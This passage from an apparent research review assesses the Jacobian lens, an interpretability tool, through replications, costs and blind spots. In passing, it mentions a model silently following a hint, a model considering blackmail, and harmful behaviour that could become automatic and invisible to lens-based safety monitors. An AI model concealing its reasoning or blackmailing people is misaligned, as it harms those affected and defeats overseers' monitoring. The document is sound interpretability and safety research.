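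A lens limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. The reviewer concludes from these variants that most of the gain comes from including later positions. For example, in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model retrieves facts about Jordan as soon as it reaches the name. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word there, but it is plausible later on.

Yan and colleagues found a less clear pattern in Qwen3-8B. They varied which pairs of positions they included in the average, and counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten tokens.

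| Pairs of positions in the average | Mean number of places |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Same position only | 17.1 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 |
| 20% with the largest Jacobians | 22.1 |
| 1% with the largest Jacobians | 16.5 |

Including effects on later positions as well as the current one helped little, and leaving out the current position did more harm. This comparison shows that many pairs of positions contribute mostly noise. It does not refute the reviewer's explanation, because the models and tests differ and it does not include a logit lens.

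A useful lens needs surprisingly few texts. In Sonnet 4.5, a lens built from ten texts outperformed the logit and tuned lenses, and using up to 1,000 texts improved it only modestly. The reviewer and two colleagues built one for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from four texts, in about an hour on eight H200 processors. It seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it thoroughly.

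*Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's study of GPT-2 medium, estimates that processing 1,000 texts would take 6.7 hours on one much smaller processor. The sampling error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts. It was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so matching layer 20's precision at layer 4 would take about 16 times as many texts.

Once the matrix has been computed, using it requires little computation. Scoring every token in the vocabulary at one layer of GPT-2 medium adds about 17% to the computation for each generated token. Scoring only 1,000 chosen tokens at five layers adds less than 2%.

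### Replications and expected errors

In the same study, the plain Jacobian lens predicted GPT-2 medium's next token less well than the logit lens did. A few directions in J were about ten times as strong as the direct path through the residual stream, and they gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. To correct this, the engineer added a multiple of the identity matrix to J, giving J + λI. At layer 12, this raised the score to 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

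As λ grows, the corrected lens turns into the logit lens, so it was certain to match the logit lens eventually. Only an improvement beyond the logit lens shows that J adds something, and here that improvement is small and comes from one model. Next-token prediction is also the test on which the Jacobian lens did worst in Sonnet 4.5, so the original result does not contradict the claim that the lens reveals intermediate concepts.

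*J-Lens*, a second attempt with GPT-2 by a self-described beginner, is harder to reconcile with the original results. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, although including later positions should help with this. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the typical rank of the correct token in the early layers from about 8,300 to 400, so an average can evidently depend heavily on a few unusual positions. Even then, the logit lens was far better. The logit lens is known to work well on GPT-2, and neither study tested hidden intermediate concepts.

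The results replicated much better in a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, where the reviewer and colleagues reproduced several of the original experiments with a lens built from 25 texts. They also found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the readouts for ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be prose or the start of a poem. Suppressing these tokens' lens vectors made the model worse at working out the context, though the reviewer calls this result preliminary.

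Even so, the reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that are not there. Averaging Jacobians over general text is a crude way to find a concept's direction, and many concepts have no token of their own. Errors should matter more for interventions than for reading, because removing an inaccurate vector leaves part of the concept behind, and adding one also adds the error. The reviewer therefore recommends using the lens to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour, but not to confirm them.

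A reader's reply to the review supports this caution. The reader used a lens to detect when Qwen2.5-7B was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts. This advantage was smaller than the reader had required in advance.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also lists the restriction to single tokens as a limitation. In a test where the model considered blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this by averaging the activations just before a given word in many passages, then correcting for how activations vary together. Under the conditions of Stein's lemma, this would approximate the Jacobian lens. The new lens did recover "blackmail", but like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, a problem that using derivatives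 had reduced.

The lens is also unreliable in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these layers contain no expressible concepts or whether the lens fails to find them. *R-Lens*, a variant that uses modified gradients much like those of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, suggests that the lens does miss some. For the token "Jordan", it showed "basketball" at layer 4, while the ordinary lens showed it at layer 20. Ablating its directions also reduced accuracy more than ablating the ordinary lens's directions in nearly all the models tested. It recovered concepts no better than the ordinary lens in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size. Still, an early "basketball" could partly reflect a lookup that later layers perform, as in the fitted map.

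### Rare contexts

The lens can work for rare concepts. Sonnet 4.5's readouts identified a fluorescent protein from its amino-acid sequence, although few texts mention such proteins. Ordinary texts are enough to find a concept's lens vector if adding a little of the concept to the activation makes the model more likely to name it in almost any text. The lens is more likely to miss a component of the activation that affects the output only in unusual contexts.

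Ostrow and colleagues show exactly how the average weights each direction. For a unit vector v, the length of J·v is the product of three numbers: the average size of the direction's effect on the final state, the consistency of that effect across later positions, and its consistency across texts. Consistency is 1 if the effect always points the same way and 0 if the effects cancel. For example, an announcement that today is opposite day could reverse a direction's effect and lower its consistency.

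An effect can also be consistent but too rare to contribute much to the average. Suppose a direction changes the final state by 10 in one text in 1,000, always in the same way, and has no effect in the rest. Its average effect is 0.01. A direction with an effect of 1 in every text has an average 100 times as large, even though its effect in the rare texts is only a tenth as large. A random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare texts, and a sample of ten has a 99% chance. Using the median instead of the mean would remove the rare effect entirely.

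The success of lenses built from ten texts shows that a few texts are enough to estimate what most texts have in common. The tests involved mostly familiar material, such as planets, rhymes and misspelled words, so this success is no evidence about rare contexts. Gurnee and colleagues also tried restricting the kinds of text in the average and found no meaningful improvement, but they were not testing for effects specific to rare contexts.

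Trained networks may reduce cancellation by themselves. Ostrow and colleagues trained small two-layer models to predict sequences in which a visible key reversed the meaning of a signal half the time. In an ideal predictor, the signal's effects would cancel completely across contexts. The effects were much more consistent in the trained models, perhaps because the models had converted the signal into a form that no longer depended on the key. It is uncertain whether large language models do the same.

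The lens can miss information even in common contexts. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readouts. Swapping the lens vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readouts. The same swap changed its answer to 65. The model evidently used the length in both cases, but in a form that the lens could read only when the task required the number itself.

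This matters for safety monitoring, where the behaviour may be too rare or too routine to appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the lens sufficient for this purpose, and warn that a harmful behaviour might become automatic if training reinforced it enough. For a rare context, one could average Jacobians over texts from that context, as Hernandez and colleagues did for single relations, and compare the result with the general lens. This would take little computation if ten texts are enough there too, but one would first have to know which context to examine.
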